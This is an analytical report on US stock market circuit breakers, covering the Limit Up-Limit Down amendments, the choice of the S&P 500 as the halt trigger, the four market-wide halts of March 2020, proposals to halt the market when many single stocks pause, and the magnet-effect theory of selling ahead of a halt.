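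**Amendment 10** changed the first reference price for a stock that opens without a trade. The Plan had used the midpoint between the first bid and the first offer. For example, if a thinly traded fund closed at $50 and the first quotes the next morning were a bid of $20 and an offer of $50, the midpoint was $35, and the double-width band then in force ran from $28 to $42. Because the fund was still worth about $50, buyers soon reached the $42 limit and triggered an unnecessary pause. Amendment 10 replaced the midpoint with the previous day's close, which gives a band of $40 to $60. The exchanges were already working on this before 24 August, and their analysis suggested that the change could remove 80% to 90% of these unnecessary pauses.

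Amendment 10 bases a stock's price bands on the previous close if the stock opens without a trade. That close is out of date after a big overnight fall, so the amendment could cause pauses on days when a market-wide halt is likely. The Working Group checked this against 101 pauses on 9 and 12 March 2020. It found that 31 came within 30 seconds of the open, soon enough for an outdated close to be the cause, but 15 of those 31 stocks had opened with a trade, so the previous close played no part in their bands. Only three of the 101 pauses were in S&P 500 stocks, which almost always open with a trade. Amendment 10 therefore has little effect on the index, though it may affect smaller securities.

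Amendment 12 was meant to stop stocks and funds from pausing again right after they reopened. In 2015, a fund could finish its reopening auction with many sellers still waiting, who then pushed it straight into another limit state. One market maker told the NYSE's researchers there was "no point in ending a halt if we're just going to hit another one". Exchanges could also start trading before the new bands arrived, which allowed 4,059 trades outside the bands, in 453 securities, on 24 August alone.

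Amendment 12 and the exchange rules that accompanied it introduced the current extended auctions and required other exchanges to wait for the auction and new price bands before resuming trading. The exchanges' original version of the amendment would have removed the Plan's provisions on straddle states, but they later asked to keep them. The SEC then approved the amendment on 19 January 2017.

The amendment makes the problem of old prices in the index slightly worse. Under the old rule, other exchanges could resume trading after ten minutes if the listing exchange had not reopened the stock, and those trades would update the index as it is calculated today. Under the new rule, the last price before the pause stays in the index until the reopening auction succeeds. In a market-wide fall, the stocks with the most unmatched sellers are likely to take longest to reopen.

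Amendment 18 ended the double-width bands used after the opening. On 24 August those bands had let prices fall a long way in one step, and the narrower bands that followed had slowed the recovery. Suppose a fund with a 10% band and a reference price of $50 fell to $41 at 9:35. The double-width lower band would be $40, so trading would not pause. If the price settled at $41, the upper band after 9:45 would be $45.10. A quick rebound would pause the fund there and, if it reopened at that price, again at $49.61. A market maker described the pattern to the NYSE's researchers as "elevator down" and "stairs up". More than 60% of the day's pauses were in securities whose prices were rising, and 88% of those upward pauses came after the bands narrowed.

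In its review, the NYSE preferred to keep the bands wide for any security that had fallen at the opening until its price recovered. It was concerned that simply removing the double width would cause routine pauses in the morning. The exchanges chose that simpler change, which took effect on 24 February 2020, two weeks before the first market-wide halt under the present rules.

Amendment 18 also changed how a paused large stock affects the index in the first 15 minutes of trading. Under the old double-width band, a stock that opened at yesterday's close and fell quickly would pause at 10% down, which pulled the index toward the 7% fall that triggers Level 1. Now it pauses at 5% down, which holds the index back from 7%. Pausing after a smaller fall protects people trading that stock, but if many large stocks pause together, a market-wide fall is easier to miss.

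### Why the trigger is still an index

SPY reflected the market more accurately than the S&P 500 index did on 24 August, which is an argument for using it as the trigger for market-wide halts. The Working Group considered SPY and similar funds, S&P 500 futures and six other indices, and decided to keep the S&P 500.

Its main objection to using a fund or a future was that one large order can move the price of a single traded product when the market hasn't changed. On 21 December 2020, a sudden burst of orders took SPY from about $365 to $378.46 and back to $367.50 in less than a second. That 3.7% jump was upward, so it could not have triggered a halt under any rule, but an equally large drop on a day when the market was already down 4% would have passed the 7% trigger. Pushing the index itself down by that much would require moving the prices of hundreds of stocks.

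A traded product can also stop trading. SPY has price bands like any other Tier 1 security, and futures have their own price limits, which stopped them for the five minutes before the opening on 24 August. If a trigger were based on a fund's price, a pause in that fund would leave the whole measure stuck at an old price, whereas an index still moves when only some of its stocks pause.

The choice of product would matter a lot, as the three funds in the Cornerstone study show. SPY would have given the right signal that morning, while IVV would have given a badly wrong one. SPY's much heavier trading is a reason to trust it more, but its displayed bids and offers were also down by nearly 80% that day.

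The Working Group wanted an index that covers most industries and whose value stays close to that of heavily traded funds and futures. The Dow has only 30 companies, and the Nasdaq-100 leaves out every company listed on the NYSE. The Russell 3000 is broader than the S&P 500, but smaller stocks are more likely to open without a trade or to pause, which leaves their old prices in the index. The group accepted that, with any index, regulators have less authority over the company that calculates it than over an exchange.

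NYSE's review suggested keeping the index as a trigger and studying a second trigger based on the number of paused securities. The second trigger would at least account for stocks that have no current price for the index to use.

### A single source for the number

All US stock exchanges rely on one company's calculation to determine whether the market has fallen 7%. S&P told the Working Group that it calculates the index separately at data centres in New Jersey, Chicago and London, compares the results, and can switch from one to another if something fails. Cboe then sends the values to the feed operator from two data centres, with a third feed in reserve.

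The group still called the calculation a single point of failure, because S&P ran every copy of it and nobody maintained a fully independent backup. It recommended that a separate organisation also calculate the index. S&P said it intended to arrange this, but had not done so when the group reported in March 2021.

An independent calculation would protect the market against an outage or a software error at S&P. On 24 August 2015, S&P's computers were working correctly, so a second calculation using the same method would have shown the same 5.2% fall. A backup that also estimated the prices of stocks that weren't trading could have revealed the problem, but its operators would then have had to decide which figure to believe.

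An S&P error check called an auto hold has also frozen an index, by keeping an old value on display after an unusually large move. In an enforcement case over an index of volatility futures, the SEC found that an undisclosed auto hold had led S&P to publish unchanging values that did not reflect current futures prices, in violation of the Securities Act. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2023) later announced that it would end real-time auto holds from 20 November 2023, but kept those on individual constituents while it reviewed them. If such a hold applied to a large S&P 500 stock during a crash, the index would use an old price for the stock even though it was still trading.

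## How did the two levels behave together in March 2020?

In March 2020 the S&P 500 fell far enough to halt the whole US market four times in eight trading days. On those four days, only four stocks in the index paused individually before the market-wide halts. The single-stock bands had more effect afterwards, when some stocks reopened and soon paused again, usually because their prices were rising.

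### The four halts

The covid-19 pandemic lay behind all four falls. A collapse in the oil price added to the first, after Saudi Arabia announced plans to pump more. The MWCB Working Group gives these times and index values:

| Date | Halt began | Halt ended | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | 8.0% down | 7.6% down |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | 9.6% down | 9.5% down |
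| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | 12.2% down | 12% down |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | 9.8% down | 5.2% down |

All four halts were Level 1, and each day the index later fell below where it stood when trading halted. On 9 March it first recovered to a 5.5% loss soon after trading resumed. On 12 March it also recovered a little before falling again. On 16 March it came within one percentage point of the Level 2 threshold. On 18 March it kept falling after trading resumed, then recovered nearly half its loss by the close.

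### Before the halts

Three S&P 500 stocks had paused before the market-wide halt on 9 March, one before the halt on 18 March, and none before the halts on 12 and 16 March. So few stocks paused because of how fast the market fell and how low it opened. On the first three days, much of the fall came overnight, and the bands don't apply to opening auctions. On 16 March no stock could have paused first, because a limit state has to last 15 seconds and the market halted after one second.

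The index fell slowly on 18 March. It began to drop at about 10:45 and was 7% down 131 minutes later. Even if the whole 7% came in that time, the index was losing only about 0.05% a minute, which keeps the five-minute average less than 0.2% above the current price. The rule for updating reference prices can add about 1% to that gap. A large stock falling in line with the index therefore stayed nearly four percentage points above its lower band.

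The index also lagged on 9 March, even though S&P had by then switched to prices from all exchanges. Connault (2020), in *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*, reconstructed the first minutes of trading for the exchange IEX. SPY was already down 7% at about 9:10, before regular trading began. The index was down only 3.6% at 9:30:01 and 5.6% two seconds later. By then, only 200 of the 369 S&P 500 stocks listed on the NYSE had traded, compared with all 136 listed elsewhere.

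The index still used Friday's closing prices for the other 169 stocks, because S&P accepted only regular-hours trades of at least the standard size and none of these stocks had yet had one anywhere. Connault estimates that an index based on current values would have halted the market at 9:30:01, more than four minutes earlier than it did. By that estimate, the three large-stock pauses that morning came after the market should already have halted, and no stock could have paused before a halt at 9:30:01.

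The bands did act first for smaller securities, which have little or no weight in the S&P 500. The Working Group counted 101 pauses on 9 and 12 March, and only three were in S&P 500 stocks. The group doesn't give the hours it covered, but exactly three S&P 500 stocks paused before the market-wide halts on those days, so it probably stopped counting when the market halted. If so, smaller companies and funds had 98 pauses in about ten minutes of trading, more than twice the average for a whole day in 2025.

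Pauses were common throughout March. Cao, Schwartz and Cizel (2020), in *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*, found that trading paused at least once that month in the stocks of more than 28% of companies listed on the NYSE or Nasdaq, compared with 1.4% in January. On a typical day in March, pauses affected about 5% of listed companies, or more than 200.

Few large stocks paused before the four market-wide halts in March 2020, so those events did not test the most worrying case, in which paused stocks keep the index above the market's real level. The Working Group accepted that it could not settle from its data whether many single-stock pauses should themselves trigger a market-wide halt.

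### After the restart

If a stock pauses within minutes of reopening, its price has already moved far from the auction price. The Working Group treated frequent pauses of this kind as a possible sign that stocks had reopened too soon, and looked for them in the first five and the first 30 minutes after trading resumed.

In almost all cases, it found more pauses at the upper band than at the lower one, though on 18 March the numbers were about equal. The bands mainly interrupted recoveries, as they had in August 2015. If the halts had merely postponed a wave of selling, most of the pauses should have been at the lower band.

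Either the auctions had set prices too low, or too few people were willing to sell in the minutes that followed. Moise (2023) provides some support for the second explanation in *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis*. She studied single-stock pauses from January to April 2020, leaving out the market-wide halts, and checked whether each stock's price kept moving in the same direction after a pause or turned back. She counted in stock-days (one stock on one day).

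| Stocks | Stock-days with pauses | Share in which the price turned back |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 55 | 85% |
| All Tier 1 | 311 | 76% |
| Tier 2 | 2,539 | 79% |

Moise treats a price reversal after a pause as a sign that a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers caused the pause, while news about the company would have moved the price permanently. If the same was true after the market-wide halts, many of the upward pauses did little damage because they stopped prices that were overshooting. But her figures don't separate the minutes after those halts from the rest of the four months.

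The upward pattern had exceptions. On 9 March, large companies outside the S&P 500 that had opened before the halt had more downward pauses than upward ones. Some funds are also designed to rise when the market falls, so an upward pause in one of them may indicate renewed selling elsewhere.

The most pauses came after the 16 March halt, when few stocks had opened beforehand. Across the halts, S&P 500 stocks that had not opened before trading stopped were more likely to pause afterwards than those that had. This is probably because buyers and sellers have a recent price to work from if a stock has traded for even a few minutes. If it hasn't opened, the reopening auction has to set the first price of the day while almost nothing else is trading.

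The orders that traders post during a halt are a poor substitute for real trades as a guide to value. Connault found that just before trading reopened on 9 March, the highest bid on Nasdaq for the fund QQQ was $205 and the lowest offer was $187. In normal trading the exchange would have matched those orders at once. During the halt, they left an $18 range for anyone using them to estimate the fund's value.

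The late halt on 9 March may therefore have helped in one way, by letting hundreds of stocks open first. An accurate index would have prevented four minutes of trading below the 7% threshold, but more stocks would then have had their first price set in a reopening auction. The size of that advantage is hard to judge from 16 March, because that day also had the largest fall, which would have caused more pauses anyway.

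An earlier task force of exchanges, regulators and trading firms had considered loosening the market-wide rule at the opening, either by starting it at 9:45 or by setting a higher trigger for the first 15 minutes. After 9 March, several members doubted that such early halts made sense, but they changed their minds as more halts followed. The task force kept the rule unchanged, partly because the first 15 minutes are often the most volatile of the day and because traders had become familiar with the rule.

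Every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, though not all at once. When the halt on 9 March ended, 28 stocks in the index had yet to trade that day, and the last of them, the property company UDR, first traded 14 and a half minutes later. The quickest restart was on 18 March, when firms had already been through three halts, the fall had been gradual, and every stock had been trading all morning.

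The design of the reopening auction seems to have mattered too. NYSE Arca and Cboe's BZX exchange reopened the funds they listed through auctions with price limits, known as collars, and automatic extensions. Nasdaq had no such extensions for reopenings after a market-wide halt. Over the four days, funds with collars and extensions were less likely to pause in the first five or 30 minutes after reopening than funds without them.

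This suggests that a few more minutes in the auction can prevent a five-minute pause in a fund's trading soon afterwards, which is why exchanges introduced extended auctions after August 2015. The comparison is rough, because the exchanges list different funds, some of which may already have been more volatile. Nasdaq has since adopted collars with extensions.

### Did the halts calm the market?

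The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market "without causing harm". The evidence that they calmed the market is weaker than the evidence that they worked mechanically. Exchanges stopped trading in every stock promptly each time, although futures and options stopped a little late.

The group measured volatility by how much the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer moved each second, and found that it decreased after the reopenings. But three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices normally swing most, so volatility would probably have decreased even without a halt. The group had no similar market fall without a halt to compare with these four.

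One morning in August 2015, for example, SPY recovered from its low within minutes without any market-wide halt. If the published index had triggered a halt at the low, the recovery would have looked like proof that halts work.

The group is also inconsistent about how calm the market became. It found in its analysis that volatility after the reopenings was near the level of the other turbulent days that spring, and that only funds returned close to January levels, but it wrote in its conclusions that the market as a whole had returned to January levels. January was a quiet month, so the analysis describes a much smaller improvement than the conclusions do.

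Reopening auctions were smaller than ordinary opening auctions, but on the three days with early halts the two combined were about as large as opening auctions had been in January. The group took this as a sign that buyers and sellers had not disappeared. The comparison with January is again generous, because trading in SPY before the opening was five to nine times as heavy on the halt days. The five most active firms accounted for a larger share of the reopening auctions than of the opening ones in almost every category, so the restart depended heavily on a few participants.

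The halt on 18 March is the most informative because it came at midday, when every stock was already trading. In the minutes before it, the number of shares available at the best prices was close to January levels for most types of security, so there was little sign of the loss of liquidity that a halt is supposed to relieve. After trading resumed, the index fell almost another three percentage points before it rallied. Nobody can tell whether it would have fallen further without the halt, but this is poor evidence that the halt calmed the market.

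"Without causing harm" is also a broad claim given what the group measured. It looked at prices, auctions and liquidity, but not at what the halts cost investors who needed to sell during those 15 minutes. Some traders were also better informed than others. Connault found that during the 9 March halt, the exchanges' own data feeds kept most of their usual detail, but traders who relied on the consolidated feed got almost no new price information.

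The group's membership is another reason for caution. It consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, which write and enforce the halt rules, with advisers from BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street, Morgan Stanley and Virtu. These organisations had the best data and practical knowledge, but they were judging a system they run or trade in every day. The earlier task force had also avoided recommending changes unless it could identify a specific fault, which favoured the existing rules.

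The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' international trade body, reached a similar conclusion in *Circuit breakers and market quality* (2022). It used detailed trade and quote data to compare conditions before and after each halt for the smallest companies in the S&P 500 and similar companies just outside it. On average, returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative once trading resumed. The halts had much the same effect on companies inside and outside the index, which suggests that trading by index funds made little difference.

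That comparison can't show what the halts achieved, though, because the exchanges halted trading in both groups of companies. The before-and-after results have the same weakness as the Working Group's, since a halt begins when selling is unusually heavy, and such selling tends to ease even without a halt.

The World Federation of Exchanges also compared market-wide halts with single-stock ones. Its paper *Circuit breakers and market quality* associates market-wide halts with a larger drop in selling pressure. But the federation also reports that the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after market-wide halts than after single-stock halts. Both results are plausible. There is more selling to relieve when the whole market is falling, and a trader who buys one stock after a market-wide halt can't easily offset the risk with other stocks if they are all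 volatile.

The change in trading costs is less clear. The study's abstract says they fell, but Investment Executive, a financial news site, reported that the study found wider gaps between bids and offers after the halts. Both could be true if the abstract refers to what traders actually paid, since many trades take place inside the quoted gap.

A separate study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, uses difference-in-differences, in principle a stronger method, which compares the change in something affected by an event with the change in something unaffected. It found that volatility and the gap between bids and offers increased immediately after the reopenings. Trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that the halts made conditions worse at first but helped to stabilise the market. Since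 all US stocks halted together, any unaffected comparison has to come from another day or another market, where conditions were different.

Others were more doubtful. Kodres, in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, judged that the halts slowed the falls but did not fully stop them, and noted that it is hard to know what would have happened without them. Researchers also disagree about whether the approaching threshold made prices fall faster. A source at a European exchange told Fortune (*Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week*, 2020) that single-stock halts had worked well but that market-wide ones could increase uncertainty and volatility.

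Moise gives reason to doubt the praise for single-stock halts. She compared stocks that paused with stocks that had reached or crossed a band without pausing. After the pauses, the paused stocks had higher trading costs in both tiers, and prices in Tier 2 stocks adjusted less efficiently to information. The paused stocks were probably in more trouble already, so the pauses may not have caused all of the difference.

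She also found that SPY's price made larger sudden jumps on days when more S&P 500 stocks paused. One possible reason is that SPY keeps trading while some of its holdings are paused, then adjusts abruptly when they reopen. But the link shrank by more than two-thirds once she controlled for market fear, as measured by the volatility index VIX, so much of it probably reflects market stress that caused both the pauses and the jumps.

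The studies provide good evidence that the market-wide halts were orderly, but much weaker evidence that they calmed the market. More halts would help to settle the question, but none followed in the rest of 2020 or in the next five years. In April 2025, after the US government announced new tariffs, the S&P 500 fell 4.8% one day and 6% the next. The two falls totaled more than 10%, but neither was large enough by itself to trigger a Level 1 halt.

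## Should many single-stock pauses trigger a market-wide halt?

In the United States, no number of single-stock pauses can halt the whole market. If 400 of the 500 companies in the S&P 500 paused at once, everything else would keep trading until the index was down 7%. A second trigger could halt the market once enough stocks had paused. The SEC raised the idea in 2011, and the exchanges' 2021 review left it undecided. Such a trigger would help most in a fall lasting only two or three minutes, but the one detailed proposal would also allow a halt when most stocks had barely moved.

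### The SEC's question and SIFMA's answer

In September 2011, while the SEC was still considering the Limit Up-Limit Down Plan, the exchanges proposed the current market-wide triggers. In its notice on the new triggers, the SEC (2011) asked whether pauses in many S&P 500 stocks could leave the index out of date and so delay a market-wide halt. It also asked whether enough pauses should trigger the halt directly.

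The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), which represents securities firms, banks and asset managers, liked the idea. Its letter that October, SIFMA's *Proposed Rule Changes to Update Trading Halts Due to Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2011), suggested that pauses in 5% of the index's companies might be enough to distort it, and asked the SEC's staff to test that figure on real data. The following February, SIFMA (2012) proposed a specific rule. The market would halt for 15 minutes when two conditions held at the same time:

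- at least 25 S&P 500 stocks were halted or in a limit state at their lower band
- stocks in that condition made up at least 10% of the index by weight

The count condition prevents a halt when only a few very large companies pause. Two or three of them can make up 10% of the index, but SIFMA thought that pauses in so few stocks would be manageable and less likely to mean a broad sell-off. If 25 small companies pause, the weight condition prevents a halt because almost all of the index, by weight, would still be trading.

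SIFMA wanted both thresholds doubled just after the opening and just before the close. It also offered a simpler version in case the operators of the consolidated data feed found the two-threshold test too hard to run. That version would trigger a Level 1 halt if 10% of the S&P 100, an index of about 100 of the largest companies, were halted or in a limit state.

### The double test in numbers

Index weights change daily, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose the two largest companies make up 6% and 5% of the index, and the smallest ones 0.03% each. The last column assumes that the stocks listed have all fallen 5% and no other stock has moved.

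| Stocks paused or limit-down | Count | Weight | Halt? | Fall in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two largest | 2 | 11% | No | 0.6% |
| 25 of the smallest | 25 | 0.75% | No | 0.04% |
| 40 companies of 0.2% each | 40 | 8% | No | 0.4% |
| The two largest and 23 of the smallest | 25 | 11.7% | Yes | 0.6% |
| 25 companies of 0.4% each, all in one industry | 25 | 10% | Yes | 0.5% |

The double test handles the first two rows well, which are the cases SIFMA had in mind, but not the last two. Once two giant companies have met the weight condition, any 23 other stocks complete the test, however small they are. The weight condition adds less as a few companies make up more of the index. Also, 25 sizeable companies in one industry can meet both conditions after bad news unrelated to the rest of the market. In either case, every US stock would stop trading for 15 minutes with the index down about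 half a percent.

A further condition, such as a fall of at least 3% in the index, would rule out both of those halts. SIFMA's rule had no such condition.

The simpler version also ignores direction, so ten of the largest companies could jump to their upper bands on good news and halt the whole market. The double test counts limit states only at the lower band, but under SIFMA's wording, a stock paused after a rise would still count as halted. Most pauses on 24 August 2015 followed rises, as did most of those after the market-wide halts of March 2020, so a count that includes such pauses could stop a recovery.

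### Why the exchanges wanted to wait

The main record of the debate is the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; BATS Y-Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2012), the order that approved the new market-wide triggers as a trial. It summarises ten letters from eight commenters and describes only SIFMA as asking for a trigger based on the number of paused stocks.

CME Group, which runs the main market in S&P 500 futures, also warned that in a market-wide fall, stocks could be limited, halted and reopened on "staggered timelines", so that nobody could easily tell what the index was worth. If one stock pauses at 11:00 and another at 11:03, then at 11:04 the index contains one price that is four minutes old and another that is one minute old. The mixture changes again at 11:05, when the first stock reopens just as a third reaches its band. With hundreds of stocks, a futures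 trader would struggle to work out a fair price. In a separate letter to the SEC about the price bands, CME complained that the proposed halts in individual securities covered index funds without any coordination with index futures or the market-wide halt.

The NYSE's parent company, replying for its three exchanges in May 2012, argued that it was too early to decide how many pauses should stop the market before the price bands had been used. It wanted to collect data from the trial periods of both mechanisms first. It sought no substantive changes "at this time" but accepted that the issues needed further thought.

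That was a reasonable position in 2012. The SEC could test an index trigger against decades of prices, and its order reports 13 occasions since 1962 when the market would have reached at least the new Level 1 threshold. Nobody could test a trigger based on the number of pauses in the same way, because the price bands didn't exist until 2013. Old trading records might show when a stock would have reached a band, but not what traders would have done next.

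The SEC accepted the delay, noting in its findings that a trial would give the exchanges time to use their experience with the bands to consider a trigger based on the number of paused stocks. It then asked the public again how to design such a trigger, and how much complexity and how many unnecessary halts it would add.

The trial was meant to answer this question, but it ran for about nine years and produced hardly any relevant evidence. The MWCB Working Group concluded in 2021 that March 2020 "does not shed light on this issue", since at most three S&P 500 stocks had paused before any of the four halts. It acknowledged that many pauses might precede a future halt, or that a wave of pauses without a halt might lead people to ask whether there should have been one. It still recommended making the index trigger permanent unchanged, and the SEC made it permanent in 2022.

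### What a count would catch

A count of pauses can detect a market-wide fall that the index doesn't show. If selling would otherwise push every large stock down 7% in two minutes from a flat start, the bands hold the index at about 5% down, so Level 1 never triggers and the stocks restart one by one. SIFMA's rule counts limit states as well as pauses, so it would halt the whole market almost as soon as the stocks reached their bands. The stocks would then begin reopening together, which would reduce the staggering that worried CME.

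A count of paused stocks also doesn't depend on S&P's running calculation of the index, which the Working Group called a single point of failure. The weight condition does need S&P's index weights, but as SIFMA pointed out, S&P publishes them every day, so the feed operators could load them before the opening. The count would still work if the index stopped updating during a sudden crash.

A count of pauses would be a poor backup in a slower crash, though. On 18 March 2020 the index took more than two hours to fall 7%, and only one of its stocks paused during that time. If S&P's calculation had failed that day, the count would have given no sign of trouble.

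SIFMA's rule would almost certainly not have triggered a halt during the market's fall on 24 August 2015 either. The index was too high that morning because many NYSE stocks had not opened, and an unopened stock is neither halted nor in a limit state. In the first 15 minutes, when thresholds are doubled, the rule would have required 50 S&P 500 stocks to be halted or limit-down at once, but there were only 58 pauses in heavily traded company stocks during the whole day.

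A count of paused stocks could also include stocks that have not yet opened, but it would have to start after 9:30, because many stocks are still opening then on a normal day. Nearly all NYSE stocks had usually opened by 9:35, so the count could start then. On 24 August, however, the market reached its low at about 9:35, so the halt would have come just as prices were about to recover.

SIFMA's thresholds are also much lower than its argument requires. It wanted pauses counted because they make the index inaccurate. But if stocks with 10% of the index's weight have paused at 5% down, the others have to fall 7.2% instead of 7% to trigger Level 1, a trivial error. Even with a third of the index paused, the others would have to fall only 8%. A trigger meant only to correct the index could therefore be set near a third, where a collapse in one industry would be much less likely to set it off.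 At 10%, the rule is a separate test for fast selling, and it would halt the market at a smaller fall than Level 1 does. The Working Group rejected even a 5% index trigger as too low.

### False alarms and other costs

Most limit states clear within seconds. Under SIFMA's rule, if 25 stocks with enough weight touched their lower bands together because buyers had withdrawn for a few seconds, the whole market would halt for 15 minutes. Counting only stocks that had paused would avoid most of these unnecessary halts. It would also delay a justified halt by about 15 seconds, which seems worth accepting.

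On ordinary days, a false alarm is unlikely with either method because large companies' stocks rarely pause. A sudden, broad fall that reverses by itself is the harder case.

The Working Group reported that during the Flash Crash of May 2010, CME's system stopped trading in the main S&P 500 future for five seconds after a rapid 5% drop, at about the time the market reached its low. A 15-minute market-wide halt would have protected people whose shares sold for a penny, but it would also have delayed the rebound, and price bands now provide that protection stock by stock.

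A false alarm could leave the market less protected afterwards. SIFMA's simpler version would have used up the day's Level 1 halt, which can happen only once. If pauses in ten large stocks triggered that halt at 10:00 with the index down 2%, a later fall of 7% would not stop trading, and the next index trigger would be at 13%. Designers could avoid this by making the count of paused stocks a separate level, but traders would then have another rule to learn.

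SIFMA itself gave a reason to be careful about adding halts. It had found that trading firms were not well prepared for reopenings during the trading day, and that stocks often reopened at poor prices after single-stock halts. The exchanges have since improved their reopening auctions, but a market-wide halt still requires thousands of these auctions.

A count trigger would also add complexity. At present, a program at one feed operator compares one number with three thresholds. For a count, it would have to combine limit states and pauses from both halves of the feed within seconds, check the direction of each, and add up the weights. When the task force that preceded the Working Group considered special rules for halts near the opening, it preferred the existing system for its "familiarity, certainty, and simplicity" unless someone could show a compelling reason to change it. A count trigger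 would have to meet the same standard, and there has not yet been an actual case in which it would have helped.

The count would also give anyone who needed to sell a reason to do it before the threshold was reached, since public messages would show when, for example, 22 of the required 25 stocks had reached their bands. With the weight condition satisfied and 24 stocks at their bands, one large order in a single small company could halt the market. The Working Group refused to base the trigger on a fund like SPY for much the same reason. A higher threshold doesn't remove that weakness, but it makes it harder for anyone to push the market close to a halt.

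### Other ways to connect the levels

In a 2011 letter to the SEC, James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, instead suggested a market-wide trigger based on how fast the market was falling, like the one for single stocks. If the whole market halted after a 4% drop in the index within five minutes, the trigger would act about 70 seconds into the two-minute fall, before stocks falling with the index reached their 5% bands. Nobody would have to count pauses, and the SEC could test the rule on past index values. The trigger would still depend on S&P's calculation, and it would have the same difficulty with brief crashes that reverse.

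The NYSE's parent company had called a trigger based on the number of paused stocks premature. Four years later, in its review of August 2015, the NYSE suggested studying the idea but proposed no threshold. SIFMA's numbers from 2012 were therefore still the only detailed version the Working Group had when it left the question open.

The exchanges must now review the market-wide halt after any market fall of 5%, which gives them a regular chance to reconsider whether a count of paused stocks should also trigger it. But the review, like the halt, depends on the index. If hundreds of stocks paused while the index fell 4.9%, the 5% test would not require a review, even though that day would be the best evidence yet on whether such a count is needed.

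## Do halts speed up or spread the selling they are meant to stop?

A market-wide halt can speed up selling if traders think the next threshold will close the market for the day. That probably happened in New York in October 1997 and in China in January 2016. The evidence that 15-minute halts have the same effect is much weaker. Pauses in single stocks seem to do little to other stocks in ordinary conditions, but nobody has measured their effect well in a crash.

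### Why traders might sell early

The magnet effect is the claim that prices move faster toward a halt threshold because traders hurry to act before the halt. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam published an influential model of it in 1994. Suppose a fund has to sell 100,000 shares today to repay investors who are leaving. It would normally sell half at 2:00 p.m. and half at 3:00, to give new buyers time to arrive. But if the index is close to a threshold at 2:00, a halt may prevent the fund from selling at 3:00. So it sells everything at 2:00, to too few buyers, and the price falls further than it would have. This pushes the index closer to the threshold, which gives the next fund more reason to hurry.

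In this model, the early sellers are those who have to trade whatever the price. In *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, a research review for Britain's Government Office for Science, finance professor Lucy Ackert notes that Subrahmanyam later suggested a different reaction from traders with private information. They might trade less as a halt approaches, which would raise trading costs for small investors.

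Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found a magnet effect even in a market where nobody has to trade and buyers are never scarce. Their model has one stock and two groups of investors who disagree about its prospects. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. If the price falls by a set percentage, the stock market closes until the end of the period. The effect then builds up as follows:

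1. While the market is open, the optimists can manage their debt by selling a few shares after each small fall.
2. Once the market closes, they can't sell. The stock's value could drop a long way before they can trade again, and the model assumes that investors won't accept any risk of losing everything. So they want to have no debt when the market closes.
3. They sell shares as a closure becomes likely, and only the pessimists can buy them.
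4. The pessimists buy only at a price they consider fair, so at the moment of closure the price equals their valuation, even if they own very little of the market's wealth.

For example, suppose the optimists think the stock is worth $100 and the pessimists think it is worth $90. If *s* is the pessimists' share of total wealth, then:

price without a halt rule ≈ *s* × $90 + (1 − *s*) × $100

price at closure = $90

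If the pessimists own 10% of the wealth, the price without a halt rule is about $99, so the prospect of closure can lower it by $9 without any news about the company. If they own half, the price is about $95 and can fall only $5. This explains the model's odd result that a halt rule increases volatility more when there are few pessimists.

Near the threshold, volatility rises because bad news lowers the price in two ways. It makes both optimists and pessimists value the stock less, and it makes a closure more likely, which pulls the price toward the pessimists' valuation. The effect is stronger early in the day, when a closure would last longer.

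Chen and his co-authors measure the magnet effect as the extra chance that the price reaches the threshold within a given time, compared with a market without halts. The effect is almost zero far from the threshold, grows as the price gets closer, and disappears when the price is so close that it is almost certain to reach the threshold anyway. Regulators who set a threshold by counting past falls in a market without halts will therefore underestimate how often trading will stop. The SEC relied partly on such a count when it approved the present levels in 2012.

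In the model, halts do make the most extreme daily price ranges less common, but they make middling ones more common and cause prices to jump around more within the day. The 2017 draft concluded that halts make investors worse off by stopping them from sharing risk. In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) conclude that halts can help or harm, depending on whether people trade mainly to share risk or to speculate irrationally. They also report that market data support the model's predictions about volatility and trading near a threshold.

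An investor with debts has much less to fear from a 15-minute halt than from being unable to sell until the next day. The model is therefore a better guide to Level 3, which closes the market for the rest of the day, than to Levels 1 and 2.

In theory, halts could also discourage selling. The Government Office for Science review describes a 1991 model by Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein in which buyers stay away during a crash because they don't know what price their orders will get. A halt reduces that uncertainty by giving them time to place orders. If traders expect the halt to bring buyers back, they have less reason to sell before it.

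The type of trigger may matter too. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* also finds a magnet effect in theory, but a milder one when the halt is triggered by high volatility rather than by a particular price. The US price bands have a little of this advantage, because a slow fall doesn't bring a stock steadily closer to a pause.

### New York, 27 October 1997

The first market-wide halts under the US rules came in October 1997, when the two thresholds were close together. A 350-point fall in the Dow stopped all trading for 30 minutes, and a 550-point fall stopped it for an hour. Those figures represented falls of about 5.4% and 8.5% when the exchanges chose them in January 1997, but only 4.5% and 7.1% by October, because share prices had risen.

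Trading halted at 2:36 p.m. with the Dow down 350 points, and resumed at 3:06. Another 200-point fall would trigger a one-hour halt that ran past the 4:00 p.m. close, so traders knew it would end the day's trading. The Dow fell those 200 points in 24 minutes, and the market closed at 3:30.

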